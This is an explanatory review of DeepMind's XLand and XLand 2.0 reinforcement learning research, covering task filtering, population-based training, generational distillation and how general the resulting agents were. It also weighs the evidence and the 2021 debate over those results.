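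Stooke and colleagues write that thresholds which help early learning may cause "saturation or stalling of learning later in training", so they let the thresholds change as well.

### Population-based training

The method they used for this comes from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). It adjusts hyperparameters, the training settings that a network does not learn for itself. Several networks train at the same time with different settings. At intervals, the method compares each network's performance with that of the others. It replaces the weights and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, changes the copied settings slightly at random, and continues training.

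The search takes no longer than a single training run, and the settings can keep changing until the run ends. Jaderberg and colleagues argue that changing settings during training is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the best settings may shift as the agent reaches new parts of its environment.

In XLand, the settings include the five thresholds of the task filter, the learning rate and one other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent has its own thresholds and therefore its own mix of training tasks. There is no copying between agents and no change to their settings for the first 500 million steps. After that, every 100 million steps (about half an hour), the program looks for a pair of agents in which one is clearly better. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights, thresholds and current training tasks. Each setting then has a 50% chance of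 changing. For example, the required margin over the random policy goes up or down by a factor of 1.2, and the shares m_solved and m_>cont go up or down by 0.1, or one episode in ten.

If one agent's thresholds for counting a task as solved become slightly stricter, it trains on harder tasks. If it improves faster than the others on the evaluation tasks, other agents copy its thresholds. If the tasks are too hard, it falls behind and another agent's thresholds replace its own. DeepMind therefore does not need to know in advance when to tighten the filter.

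The method's weakness is that it favours quick results, and Jaderberg and colleagues themselves describe it as greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) showed this problem in training an image classifier. The best schedules for that task usually keep the learning rate high for a long time and then lower it. Because lowering it gives an immediate boost, population-based training lowered it too soon and reached an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. The experiment did not involve XLand's task filter, but the same thing could happen there. A threshold that prepares an agent for much harder tasks may bring no gain in the next few hours and so disappear from the population.

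### Comparing agents without a plain average

Population-based training needs a way to decide which of two agents is better. Stooke and colleagues compared agents on a validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs held out of training. They did not use the average return for this comparison.

One is that returns differ in scale from game to game. Imagine a game in which the best possible return is 800 and another in which it is 40. An agent that goes from 400 to 440 on the first game raises its average by as much as an agent that goes from 0 to a perfect 40 on the second. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the best achievable result:

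normalised score on a game = agent's return ÷ best return known so far

Both returns are averaged over worlds, against the least favourable co-players available. Nobody knows the optimal policy, so the "best return known so far" is the return of the best mixture of the agents trained up to that point, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium value.

The other reason is that an average can hide complete failure. Suppose agent A gets a perfect 1.0 on 45 games out of 100 and zero on the other 55, while agent B gets 0.4 on all 100. Agent A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40, but it fails completely on more than half the games. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, and they preferred broad ability to narrow expertise.

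They therefore describe each agent by the percentiles of its normalised scores. They rank the games from the agent's worst score to its best, and the 10th percentile is the score one tenth of the way up the list. One agent Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good at every percentile compared and better at one or more. For example, if agent A scores 0 at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and agent B scores 0.4 at all three, B dominates A, so B's weights and thresholds would replace A's.

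If agent A mastered 60 games instead of 45, it would lead at the 50th percentile while B still led at the 10th and 20th. Neither would dominate, and both would go on training. The full measure covers every percentile from 0 to 50. It stops at 50 so that an agent cannot make up for failing on half the games by excelling at the rest. For decisions during training, Stooke and colleagues used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and required a combined gain of more than 1%.

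They also considered judging agents by their worst game. But some games are impossible and every agent scores zero on them, so the worst score would stay at zero even as agents improved.

Redundant tasks can still distort percentiles. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that two hundred tasks can look different and still test the same skill, which biases any average over them. Similarly, if 60 of 100 games are near-copies of one easy game, an agent that can play that game will have a good median. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a weighting that ignores redundant tasks. Stooke and colleagues instead tried to build a balanced set, with equal numbers of games at each level of competitiveness and for each number of options, but this helps only with the features they thought to balance.

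### Five generations of agents

Stooke and colleagues report that, even with changing tasks, the limitations of reinforcement learning and neural network training made it hard to train agents on XLand from scratch. They therefore trained five populations of agents one after another, using the best agent from each to help train the next.

The new agents learned from this teacher by distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the outputs of an earlier one. For the first 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours, the new agent had an extra term in its training objective:

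penalty = (1 − r) × difference between the teacher's and the new agent's action probabilities

Here r is the reward from the previous timestep. The penalty pushes the new agent towards the teacher's choices while it is looking for a rewarding state, and drops to zero when the agent finds one. After 4 billion steps the penalty ended and the agent learned from rewards alone.

The new agent chose its own actions throughout, and the teacher only supplied the probabilities for the situations that came up. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) supports this choice. In experiments on small, randomly generated problems, students that learned from their own experience matched the teacher in about a third as many steps as students that learned from the teacher's experience. This is probably because a beginner's mistakes lead to situations that a good teacher never gets into, and the beginner needs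 advice on those situations.

An agent that only imitates its teacher would tend to stop improving at the teacher's level. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that also learned from their own rewards did better than agents that only imitated, and the gap widened during training.

It is less obvious why a new network should do better than the old one with more training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes XLand's successor, suggests that starting fresh with a teacher helps an agent overcome harmful internal representations from its earliest training. The successor kept a version of the task filter and the distillation, but did not use population-based training for its teacher.

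Each generation's best agent also became a co-player for later generations. The pool of co-players started with only one that did nothing and one that acted at random, and by the fifth generation it also included four trained agents. This enlarged the task space without adding worlds or games, because playing a familiar game against a capable opponent counts as a new task.

The same four agents raised the best known returns used to normalise scores. If a new agent doubles the best known return on a game, every other agent's normalised score on that game halves, although none of them has become worse. Validation scores from different generations are therefore not directly comparable. Stooke and colleagues reported progress on a separate test set, with the same co-players for all generations.

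### Rewarding the agent for undoing its own work

A new generation could also have a different training objective. In the first two generations, the main difficulty was to get agents to earn any reward at all. Stooke and colleagues addressed it with self reward-play, in which the agent earns reward for reaching its goal and then for undoing it. The reward at each timestep is

r(self reward-play) = |r(now) − r(one timestep earlier)|

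Suppose the goal is to have the black cube near the purple cube, and the ordinary rewards over eight timesteps are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. From the second timestep on, the self reward-play rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The agent earns 1 for bringing the cubes together, 1 for separating them and 1 for bringing them together again. The calculation of future return restarts after each of these rewards, so the agent learns to make the next change as quickly as possible.

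Under the ordinary reward, an agent has a reason to avoid moving objects, because it cannot see its reward and a move might end one it is already receiving. Self reward-play removes this reason, because the agent earns no reward unless it changes something. It also gives the agent problems of a suitable difficulty, since the agent has to reverse a change it has just made.

The drawback is that the agent learns to leave a rewarding state as soon as it reaches one. Stooke and colleagues accepted this in the first two generations and compared agents by participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. The resulting agent earned some reward on most tasks, but often only a little. From the third generation, they returned to the ordinary reward and compared agents by their percentiles. The third generation could still learn from a teacher that could find rewarding states, and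 then had to learn to stay in them.

### How the three loops fit together

The innermost loop is reinforcement learning, which updates each agent's network every few seconds. This loop can improve an agent only on the tasks it receives.

The middle loop works over hours. The filter keeps replacing tasks as the agent's returns change, and population-based training adjusts the filter's thresholds. This loop also corrects a weakness of the inner loop, in which an agent can earn increasing returns on its own training tasks while neglecting other kinds of game. Such an agent will do badly at the lower percentiles of the validation set, and an agent with broader ability may replace it.

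The outer loop takes days. Each generation has new networks, a better teacher, a stronger co-player and a higher standard for the normalised scores, and sometimes a new objective.

Apart from the co-players, the tasks are built from the same parts throughout. The fifth generation has the same four relations, kinds of object and types of tile as the first. Stooke and colleagues therefore call the process only "potentially open-ended", limited by what the task space can express and by the capacity of the agent's network.

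## Did the XLand agents keep improving, and how general were they?

DeepMind's 2021 agents got better at held-out tasks from one generation to the next. The final agent earned some reward on every generated test task that its makers considered solvable. There is much less evidence that the agents would have kept improving, and all the tests took place inside XLand.

### How DeepMind tested the agents

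Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of tasks kept out of training. The larger set, generated by a program, has 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. The agent played each pairing with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player did nothing, one acted at random, and the other five were agents that DeepMind had trained earlier in the project on simpler versions of the tasks, such as games with a single predicate. Every generation played with the same seven co-players, so test scores are comparable across generations.

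The training tasks came from much the same generator, so an agent could score highly on the larger set even if it had overfitted to that generator.

The smaller set of 42 tasks, which the researchers wrote by hand, helps with this problem. It includes versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. In other tasks, the agent has to stop a sphere from rolling down a slope, or reach an object on a high floor with no ramp leading to it. The generator would produce many of these situations very rarely or never. However, the hand-written tasks use the same physics, objects and goal language as the rest of XLand.

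### Scores after two generations and after five

| Measure on the 11,746 test tasks | After generation two | After generation five |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (share of tasks with any reward) | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

Participation is easy to achieve, because an agent only has to satisfy its goal for one timestep out of 900. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the final agent never scored and concluded that all of them were impossible, even for a human. Most required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. Excluding these tasks, the agent's participation is 100%.

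Some caution is needed here because the researchers identified the impossible tasks by looking at the agent's failures. Getting a co-player onto a particular floor is also sometimes possible. One hand-written task requires this, with a co-player that follows the agent around, and the agent failed it too.

The percentiles are more informative about skill. A 10th percentile of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference result on about nine games in ten. The rise from 23% is therefore the clearest sign that later generations became more reliable on their worst games. Part of this rise came from the change of objective, because the first two generations learned to leave a rewarding state as soon as they reached it.

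A normalised score can exceed 100% because the reference on the test set is the best result of a fixed group of earlier agents, not the best possible score. If the best mixture of those earlier agents gets 400 on a game and the new agent gets 448, the new agent's normalised score is 448/400, or 112%. If a perfect player could get 700, the new agent has reached only 64% of the possible score. The final median of 112% means that the agent beat the reference by at least 12% on half the games.

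The choice of reference agents also affects comparisons between kinds of game. The final agent's normalised scores were highest on competitive games, on goals with many predicates and on goals that involve moving one object to another. Stooke and colleagues conclude that their method improved agents most on the most challenging kinds of game. But some of the reference agents had trained only on simple games, so the scores on complicated games may be high partly because the reference agents were weak at them.

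The hand-written tasks give a firmer measure of performance, because no player can earn more than 900 on any of them. The final agent averaged 585, or 65% of that limit. Its share of the best achievable score must be somewhat higher, since even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. However, the agent never earned any reward on six of the 42 tasks.

### What each part of the training system contributed

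Stooke and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see how much worse it did. In the first set, they trained agents from scratch. With the task filter and self reward-play (rewarding the agent for reaching its goal and then undoing it), participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. Removing either the filter or parts of self reward-play lowered participation substantially. With both methods removed, the agents learned no meaningful policy.

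The second set resembled generation three, with a teacher at the start, and the agents trained for 20 billion steps in total. The researchers compared their 10th-percentile scores:

- Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the goal-attentive network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%.
- Removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

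It is not entirely clear whether the 65% loss is relative to the full system or to the version that had already lost the other two parts. If the three losses compound, the last agent reached about a fifth of the full system's score (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.20). Either way, the filter made the largest difference of the three.

This is good evidence that choosing tasks by difficulty helps an agent learn in XLand, but weaker evidence about saturation. The runs lasted only a tenth as long as the final generation, so they cannot show whether an agent without the filter would have caught up later or levelled off at a lower score. The reported spread is also the gap between the best and worst agents in one population, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

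### Generation five against a longer generation four

Stooke and colleagues tested whether the agents needed new generations or just more training. After picking generation four's best agent as the teacher for generation five, they kept training generation four and compared the two populations over the same amount of further training. Generation five overtook generation four on the 10th-percentile score, both in the average agent and in the best one.

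Generation four still had its task filter and population-based training during this time, so adapting the tasks was not enough to match what a new generation could do. Something in the older agents, such as a network that had become harder to change, may have held them back. But this is a single comparison, and it does not separate the effect of a fresh network from the effects of the extra co-player and new teacher that generation five also had.

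The behaviour of the two generations' final agents differed on the hand-written tasks as well:

| Task | Generation four | Generation five |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Takes the opponent's cube but often gets lost on the way back | Usually finds its way back to its base |
| Hide and seek, as hider | Moves about somewhat randomly | Moves away from the seeker, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform |
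| Hide and seek, as seeker | Stands still once it sees the hider | Follows the hider closely |
| Keep a sphere from rolling down a slope | Lifts the sphere and drops it, earning reward only while it falls | Throws the sphere up the slope and blocks it with its body |

On another task, based on rock-paper-scissors, the generation-five agent also did better without finding the intended answer. Its opponent always tried to hold a yellow sphere, which the agent could have countered by holding the purple sphere. Instead, it succeeded by stealing the yellow one. Neither generation deliberately went for the purple sphere.

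### Did the agent "never stop learning"?

Stooke and colleagues state in their technical paper's abstract that the agent never stops learning, but later they present this as an aim, writing that they "seek learning processes that do not saturate". DeepMind repeated the stronger wording in its announcement. The results support the more modest claim that the agents were still improving at some things late in a long run.

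The last two generations trained for much longer than the first three. Judging from the paper's plots, the five generations lasted roughly 15, 40, 25, 110 and 200 billion steps, so the last two account for about four fifths of the total. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, the final generation took more than six weeks.

Participation, the share of tasks on which the agent scores at all, cannot show whether learning continued at the end. It had reached 91% after generation two and could not rise beyond about 95%, because the remaining tasks were impossible. Once the curve is flat, the agent has run out of new tasks to score on, but it may still be improving on the others.

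The median score had no such known limit, but it seems to have been flattening. DeepMind's announcement shows a generation-five agent with a median of 110% and participation of 94% after 152 billion steps. The final figures in the paper are 112% and 95%. If these describe the same run, and the final agent came from its end, the last 48 billion steps, almost a quarter of the run, added only two percentage points to the median. The agent may have improved more on its weakest games.

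Hide and seek provides better evidence of continued learning. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of a generation-five agent, one every 10 billion steps, and played every copy against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking, and there was no sign that the agent had forgotten how to beat its earlier versions. Progress alternated between the roles. For a while the newest copies were the best hiders while an early copy remained the best seeker, and then seeking improved while hiding did not. The agent had never trained on hide and seek or against these copies, so it must have learned the skills in other games.

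The agent's behaviour towards other players also changed. In one test, the agent could put either of two spheres on a floor, and its opponent wanted one of them. Copies with more training more often chose the sphere that the opponent did not need, although this did not raise their average return. In a version of the game of chicken, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on, but tended to dominate much earlier versions of itself. These new behaviours count as learning in one sense, but they are not clearly improvements in skill.

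Five generations are also a short series to extrapolate from, and only the last three shared an objective. That leaves two steps between comparable generations, and only the step from four to five had a control population that kept training. The system adjusted its own tasks and thresholds, but the researchers decided to change the objective after generation two.

In the XLand experiment, combining adaptive tasks with fresh starts kept producing gains for about 390 billion steps. The experiment doesn't show whether a sixth or a tenth generation would have brought gains of similar size, and no finite experiment could show that an agent never stops learning.

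### Unfamiliar situations the agent could handle

The agent coped with some situations it had not seen in training. Each training episode had a single goal, but when Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through the episode on 500 simple tasks, the agent scored almost as well as when it started with the new goal and an empty memory.

The agent could also switch between the options within a goal. In one episode it set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. After about two and a half seconds it saw a yellow sphere and brought the pyramid to the sphere instead, which also satisfied the goal. This ability is useful, but it is less surprising than it would be in a different network, because this one had a component designed specifically to compare the options of a goal.

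In the most discussed example, an agent improvised a ramp. It had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor that no ramp led to, a situation the world generator ruled out in training. The agent moved around the block and threw objects about. After roughly five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up and reached the pyramid.

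It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move objects around when it had no better strategy. A random policy would rarely use the gadget at the right moment and then walk up the slab, which suggests some skill. But the agent earned no reward on one of the paper's hand-written tasks, in which it had to use objects to climb to a higher floor.

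The agent also seemed to combine luck and competence when it had to place two cubes near a third but not near each other. It kept rearranging the cubes for most of a minute until it happened on a correct layout, then stopped. It could not see its reward, so it had to recognise success by sight. The researchers could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Recognising a solution is a skill that applies to many tasks, but it is much easier than planning one.

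### Where the agent failed

The agent failed at several tasks that only slightly extended what it could do. For example, it sometimes built one ramp, but it failed on tasks that required several ramps to climb from floor to floor.

The agent also had trouble with tasks where it had to build a bridge from nearby objects to reach an object across a chasm. It tended to fall into the chasm and could not get out. The training worlds contained no inescapable areas, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid them. It earned some reward on a task with a narrow gap, but none on the same task with a wider one.

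The agent was also poor at influencing other players. In the task with the follower, it only had to walk to the target floor and let the co-player come along, but it never did. It could not see the co-player's goal, so it would have had to try different movements and watch how the co-player reacted. The agent experimented readily with cubes and slabs, but not in this way with other players. It also failed to herd another player towards a set of objects.

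These failures fit the view that the agent generalised along the dimensions that varied in training. The training tasks varied in their worlds, goals and object positions, and the agent could handle new combinations of these. Training did not include traps or followers, and the agent's habits failed when it met them.

### Fine-tuning on new tasks

An agent that fails a new task at first might still learn it quickly. Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent further on individual hand-written tasks, for 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) each. They used no task filter and did not tune any settings. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

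| Agent | Average return as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

On most tasks no player can earn as much as 900, so each agent achieved at least this share of the optimum. The agents trained from scratch got no reward on most tasks. Fine-tuning raised the return on every task, by 340% on average. Total return only about doubled, because the percentage gains were largest on tasks where the agent had started with very little. On the easier version of the follower task, the fine-tuned agent learned to consistently lead its co-player to the target floor.

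The zero-shot score of 39% is well below the 65% average over all 42 tasks, so the tasks chosen for fine-tuning were harder than usual for the agent, which makes the jump to 77% more impressive. The comparison with agents trained from scratch matches only the last 100 million steps, and the final agent had already gone through a generation about 2,000 times as long. The fine-tuning results therefore show that earlier training was useful for new XLand tasks, but provide little evidence about whether it was an efficient way to learn them.

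### The debate in 2021

People who responded to the results disagreed about what "generally capable" should mean. DeepMind was fairly careful in its announcement, writing that the agents were "starting to be generally capable within this task space", and the disagreement centred on the last four words.

Enthusiasts thought that no reinforcement learning agent had shown this much generality before. Some compared the XLand agent to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, which was unimpressive by later standards but improved greatly in larger versions. By one outside estimate, the XLand network had only about 3.5 million parameters, so it could be made much larger. *Notes on ALOE*, published on a researcher's website, credits the variety and density of the training tasks, and describes XLand as taking an established lesson about such tasks to its limit.

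Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner wanted to measure the trend before extending it. In *Proposal*, they described the agents as "behaving somewhat competently" and suggested searching for scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to quantities such as network size or training time. They pointed out that this is harder than for language models because the complexity of the problem varies more in reinforcement learning. A larger agent might generalise well in a simple task space and badly in a complex one, so a single curve would not be enough.

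Sceptics mainly objected that every test used the same simulator and goal language. Gravity, collisions and the effects of the gadgets never changed. Goals could refer only to particular objects, so a goal such as "move all the pyramids near each other" had to name each pyramid. Sceptics argued that the agents had learned general strategies for one large family of games, and that there was no reason to expect those strategies to work elsewhere. Critics added that the agents often solved problems by trying things until something worked, and that building simulators realistic enough for useful work would be extremely expensive.

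Defenders found the objection to constant physics strange, because humans have also only ever lived under one set of physical laws. They expected the same method to produce more general agents if DeepMind enlarged the goal language and varied the worlds more. Some also expected the learned strategies to transfer to other simulated worlds after a little fine-tuning. The sceptics answered that people still have to learn a lot about how their world works, such as how different metals behave when heated, whereas the agents encountered the same few kinds of object millions of times.

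The reply about physics is reasonable, because an agent can be useful without coping with different laws of nature. But the rest of the reply is a prediction about agents that DeepMind had not yet trained. Stooke and colleagues did not test their agents in any other simulator, with or without fine-tuning, and the failures at the chasms suggest that even a modest change to the worlds could make them fail. The 2021 results therefore support the claim of broad ability within XLand, but not the untested claim of general problem-solving beyond it.

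## Does a larger, richer task space produce more general agents?

A larger, richer task space usually produces more general agents, but the gain depends on what the extra tasks add. A maze generator can produce more tasks by placing the same 60 walls in new patterns. It can produce more varied tasks by adding doors or moving obstacles to some mazes, and more complex tasks by requiring a longer chain of steps, such as fetching a key for each of three doors. In experiments so far, extra tasks of the same kind mainly stop agents from memorising the training tasks, and agents cope best with changes in the features that varied during training. There is less evidence about the effect of more complex tasks.

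### More levels of the same game

Some of the first careful measurements came from CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built and later included in Procgen. The agent starts at the far left of a generated level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on unseen levels. The difference came from the number of levels, since all nine agents trained for the same number of steps.

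The 16 Procgen games produced a similar pattern, and agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels, while a small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to learn.

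Each Procgen agent was trained and tested on a single game. The results therefore show how many training levels an agent needs to play new levels of that game competently, but not whether it could handle a game with different rules.

### XLand 2.0 and its changing rules

DeepMind extended XLand into XLand 2.0 so that the rules would also change from task to task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes XLand 2.0 and the agent trained in it, the Adaptive Agent (AdA).

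The main addition is the production rule, which consists of a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects involved in it disappear and the new ones appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple pyramid. In another task, the same action might do nothing or destroy both objects.

To create a single-player task, a program picks a goal at random and adds a chain of one to four production rules that the player has to trigger to get the objects for that goal. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects, and dead-end rules that use up objects and produce nothing useful. Finally, it hides some of the rules, or parts of them, from the player. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, this gives at least 10^40 possible tasks.

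In a hand-written test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A player can only guess which objects to combine on the first attempt, but with several attempts it can make the wrong combination once and avoid it afterwards.

Production rules partly address the objection, raised in 2021, that every XLand task worked the same way. The underlying physics is still constant, but an agent can no longer assume that objects will react to each other as they did in the last task.

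### Learning within an episode

AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at each task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world returns to its starting state. The agent's memory carries over between trials and resets only before a new episode. Training episodes have one to six trials.

This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn. During training, the algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward over whole episodes. An agent that discovers a rule in the first trial of an episode can use it to earn reward in later trials, so training reinforces trying things out and acting on the results. During testing, the weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from what the agent has in memory.

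The memory is a Transformer-XL, a variant of the network used in language models. At each timestep, its attention mechanism compares the current situation with stored records of earlier ones and draws on the most relevant. Each of its six layers stores records of 300 timesteps. These records already contain information from further back, so in principle the agent can use information from 1,800 timesteps ago. The agent takes 7.5 actions per second, so this is four minutes, just long enough for six trials of the maximum length.

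The type of memory made a large difference. An agent with a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, could not adapt to these tasks. Adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

The number of trials in training also limited how long agents kept adapting. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When DeepMind raised the maximum in training to 24 trials and lengthened the agents' memory to match, they could keep adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes.

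### How quickly AdA adapted

DeepMind measured adaptation by the reward in the last trial of an episode:

score with k trials = reward in trial k ÷ best last-trial reward of a fine-tuned AdA

The fine-tuned AdA is a copy trained further on the test tasks. With k = 1, the score measures zero-shot performance. If the score rises as k increases, the agent is adapting.

The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, after a smaller teacher had trained for 25 billion. AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 generated test tasks. The biggest improvement came from the second trial. AdA's zero-shot score matched that of an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first attempts.

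It is less clear that AdA plans its exploration. The agent can observe how many trials remain, but its first-trial score was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that gave up early reward to gather information would probably do worse in the first of eight trials than in a single trial. The paper suggests that AdA's approach may be best for these tasks, or that training discouraged exploration by rewarding every trial, not only the last.

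DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game. People can't clear their memories between episodes, so each player attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so DeepMind also compared each group with its own best score. The experiment supports the claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people on these tasks. However, AdA had far more practice in XLand, as its 100 billion training steps would take more than a century even at 30 steps per second.

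On some tasks, only AdA or only the humans succeeded. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Humans could do this but AdA could not, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. In a version of Small Workstation with visible rules, the player has to combine eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking them off. AdA solved this task but the humans did not, probably because it requires precise control.

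### Choosing tasks from the pool

DeepMind compared three ways of choosing AdA's training tasks. Uniform sampling did far worse than the other two. No-op filtering adapts the XLand task filter, comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random. Prioritised level replay, which returns to tasks where the agent's value estimates have large errors, did best. Its advantage over filtering was clearest when the agent had many trials.

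Both adaptive methods also reached a given score in fewer training steps than uniform sampling. Filtering tries each proposed task ten times, which uses extra computation but may find better tasks early. For the same total computation, filtering was slightly ahead of prioritised replay at first and then fell behind.

Neither method aimed for complex tasks directly, but both selected tasks with more production rules as the agent improved.

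### Larger pools and more complex worlds

DeepMind trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on the test set, particularly at the 20th percentile, which reflects the tasks they do worse on. The gain was greater for a network with 75 million Transformer weights than for one with 23 million. The paper suggests that larger networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

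The number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because no agent in this experiment could have practised more than a small part of either pool. The agents trained for 25 billion steps, with 30 episodes on each task that passed the filter. An episode lasts at least 75 steps, so an agent can have trained on at most

25 billion ÷ (30 × 75) ≈ 11 million tasks

The larger pool also contains more distinct worlds and games. It combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, while the smaller one combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. Even if every episode had the maximum length, an agent would have trained in each world of the smaller pool more than 100 times on average, and in each world of the larger pool about a twelfth as often. The gain therefore probably came from the greater variety of worlds and games, not from the billions of combinations the agent never tried.

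A separate experiment tested the effect of the world's complexity while keeping the number of tasks roughly equal. One group of agents trained in 4,000 worlds, and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. Both groups had the same 50,000 games, so the main difference was how hard it was to get around.

Performance in the empty room rose with network size up to 42 million Transformer weights and then fell, while in the varied worlds it was still rising at 75 million. DeepMind concluded that a task space can be too simple for larger networks to be useful, even if it contains hundreds of millions of tasks.

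This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The two groups learned from different teachers, and the empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations that began in the original XLand. DeepMind acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of complexity. The complex worlds were also more varied than the empty room. The drop in the empty room depends on a single larger network, with 57 million weights, and DeepMind tested nothing bigger there. DeepMind also tested each group on its own kind of task, so the experiment doesn't show whether training in complex worlds makes an agent better at other tasks.

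### Larger networks and fresh students

DeepMind also trained networks with 6 million to 265 million Transformer weights on the 25-billion-task pool, for 75 billion steps each. Larger networks scored higher, with the greatest gains on tasks where agents did poorly and in later trials. Longer memories had a similar effect.

Larger networks also take more computation to run. When DeepMind gave every network the same total computation, the network with about 57 million weights performed best. On that budget, the largest network could train for only 5 billion steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest. This may be partly because large networks use the hardware inefficiently when choosing actions. If only the computation used to update the networks is counted, performance still rises with size.

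The paper notes that none of these networks had trained to convergence, "though performance increases had slowed for all models". It also reports that the main single-player AdA had not converged after its full training run of about five weeks, including the teacher. The paper presents the lack of convergence as a benefit of open-ended learning, but a slow learner with a fixed set of tasks might not have converged in that time either.

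The scaling results also depended on distillation. After 22 billion steps without a teacher, a network with 265 million Transformer weights did much worse than one with 23 million. When both learned from a small teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the larger network clearly did better.

Distillation helped even when the student was no larger than its teacher. DeepMind trained a network for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new network of the same design. The student overtook the teacher even when both had the same total number of training steps, counting the teacher's first 25 billion toward the student's total. A third generation improved on the second, but by less.

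This comparison is cleaner than the one between XLand's fourth and fifth generations, where the new generation also had an extra co-player. Here the task pool, algorithm and network design stayed the same, so something about the teacher's own network must have limited its performance. This fits DeepMind's idea that starting afresh frees an agent from harmful early representations, which more tasks would not necessarily fix.

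### An open version of XLand

Other researchers can't repeat the AdA experiments directly, because DeepMind has not made XLand public. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative that moves XLand's system of goals and production rules to a simple 2D grid. It can simulate millions of steps per second on a single graphics processor and comes with four ready-made benchmarks of increasing diversity, each with a million or more combinations of goals and rules.

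Nikulin and colleagues used PPO to train a much simpler agent than AdA, with a recurrent memory. After 25 trials per task, its results were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. On the most diverse benchmark, they trained it for one trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, and it still fell short.

This does not contradict DeepMind's results. An agent with a plain recurrent memory also failed to adapt in DeepMind's comparison, and Nikulin and colleagues hid both the goals and the rules, whereas AdA could always see its goal. Their work makes this kind of task space available to other researchers but does not reproduce AdA's performance. It also shows that even a million tasks and a trillion steps cannot make up for an unsuitable agent.

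They also ran a stricter test of generality than DeepMind's generated test set. They trained the agent on a million tasks that included every type of production rule but left out some types of goal, then tested it on the missing goals. The agent performed much worse in testing than in training on every benchmark, including the simplest.

### Which kinds of variety help

*XLand-MiniGrid* did not vary the number of tasks and their similarity separately, but *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) did, using transformers that learn from examples in their input rather than from rewards. The study trained 480 models on sets of 4 to 2,048 tasks and used an angle between 15° and 180° to control how much the tasks could differ. Models trained on many similar tasks did well on new tasks from the same narrow range but badly on tasks outside it. Models did well outside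 their training range only when the training tasks were both numerous and different enough from each other.

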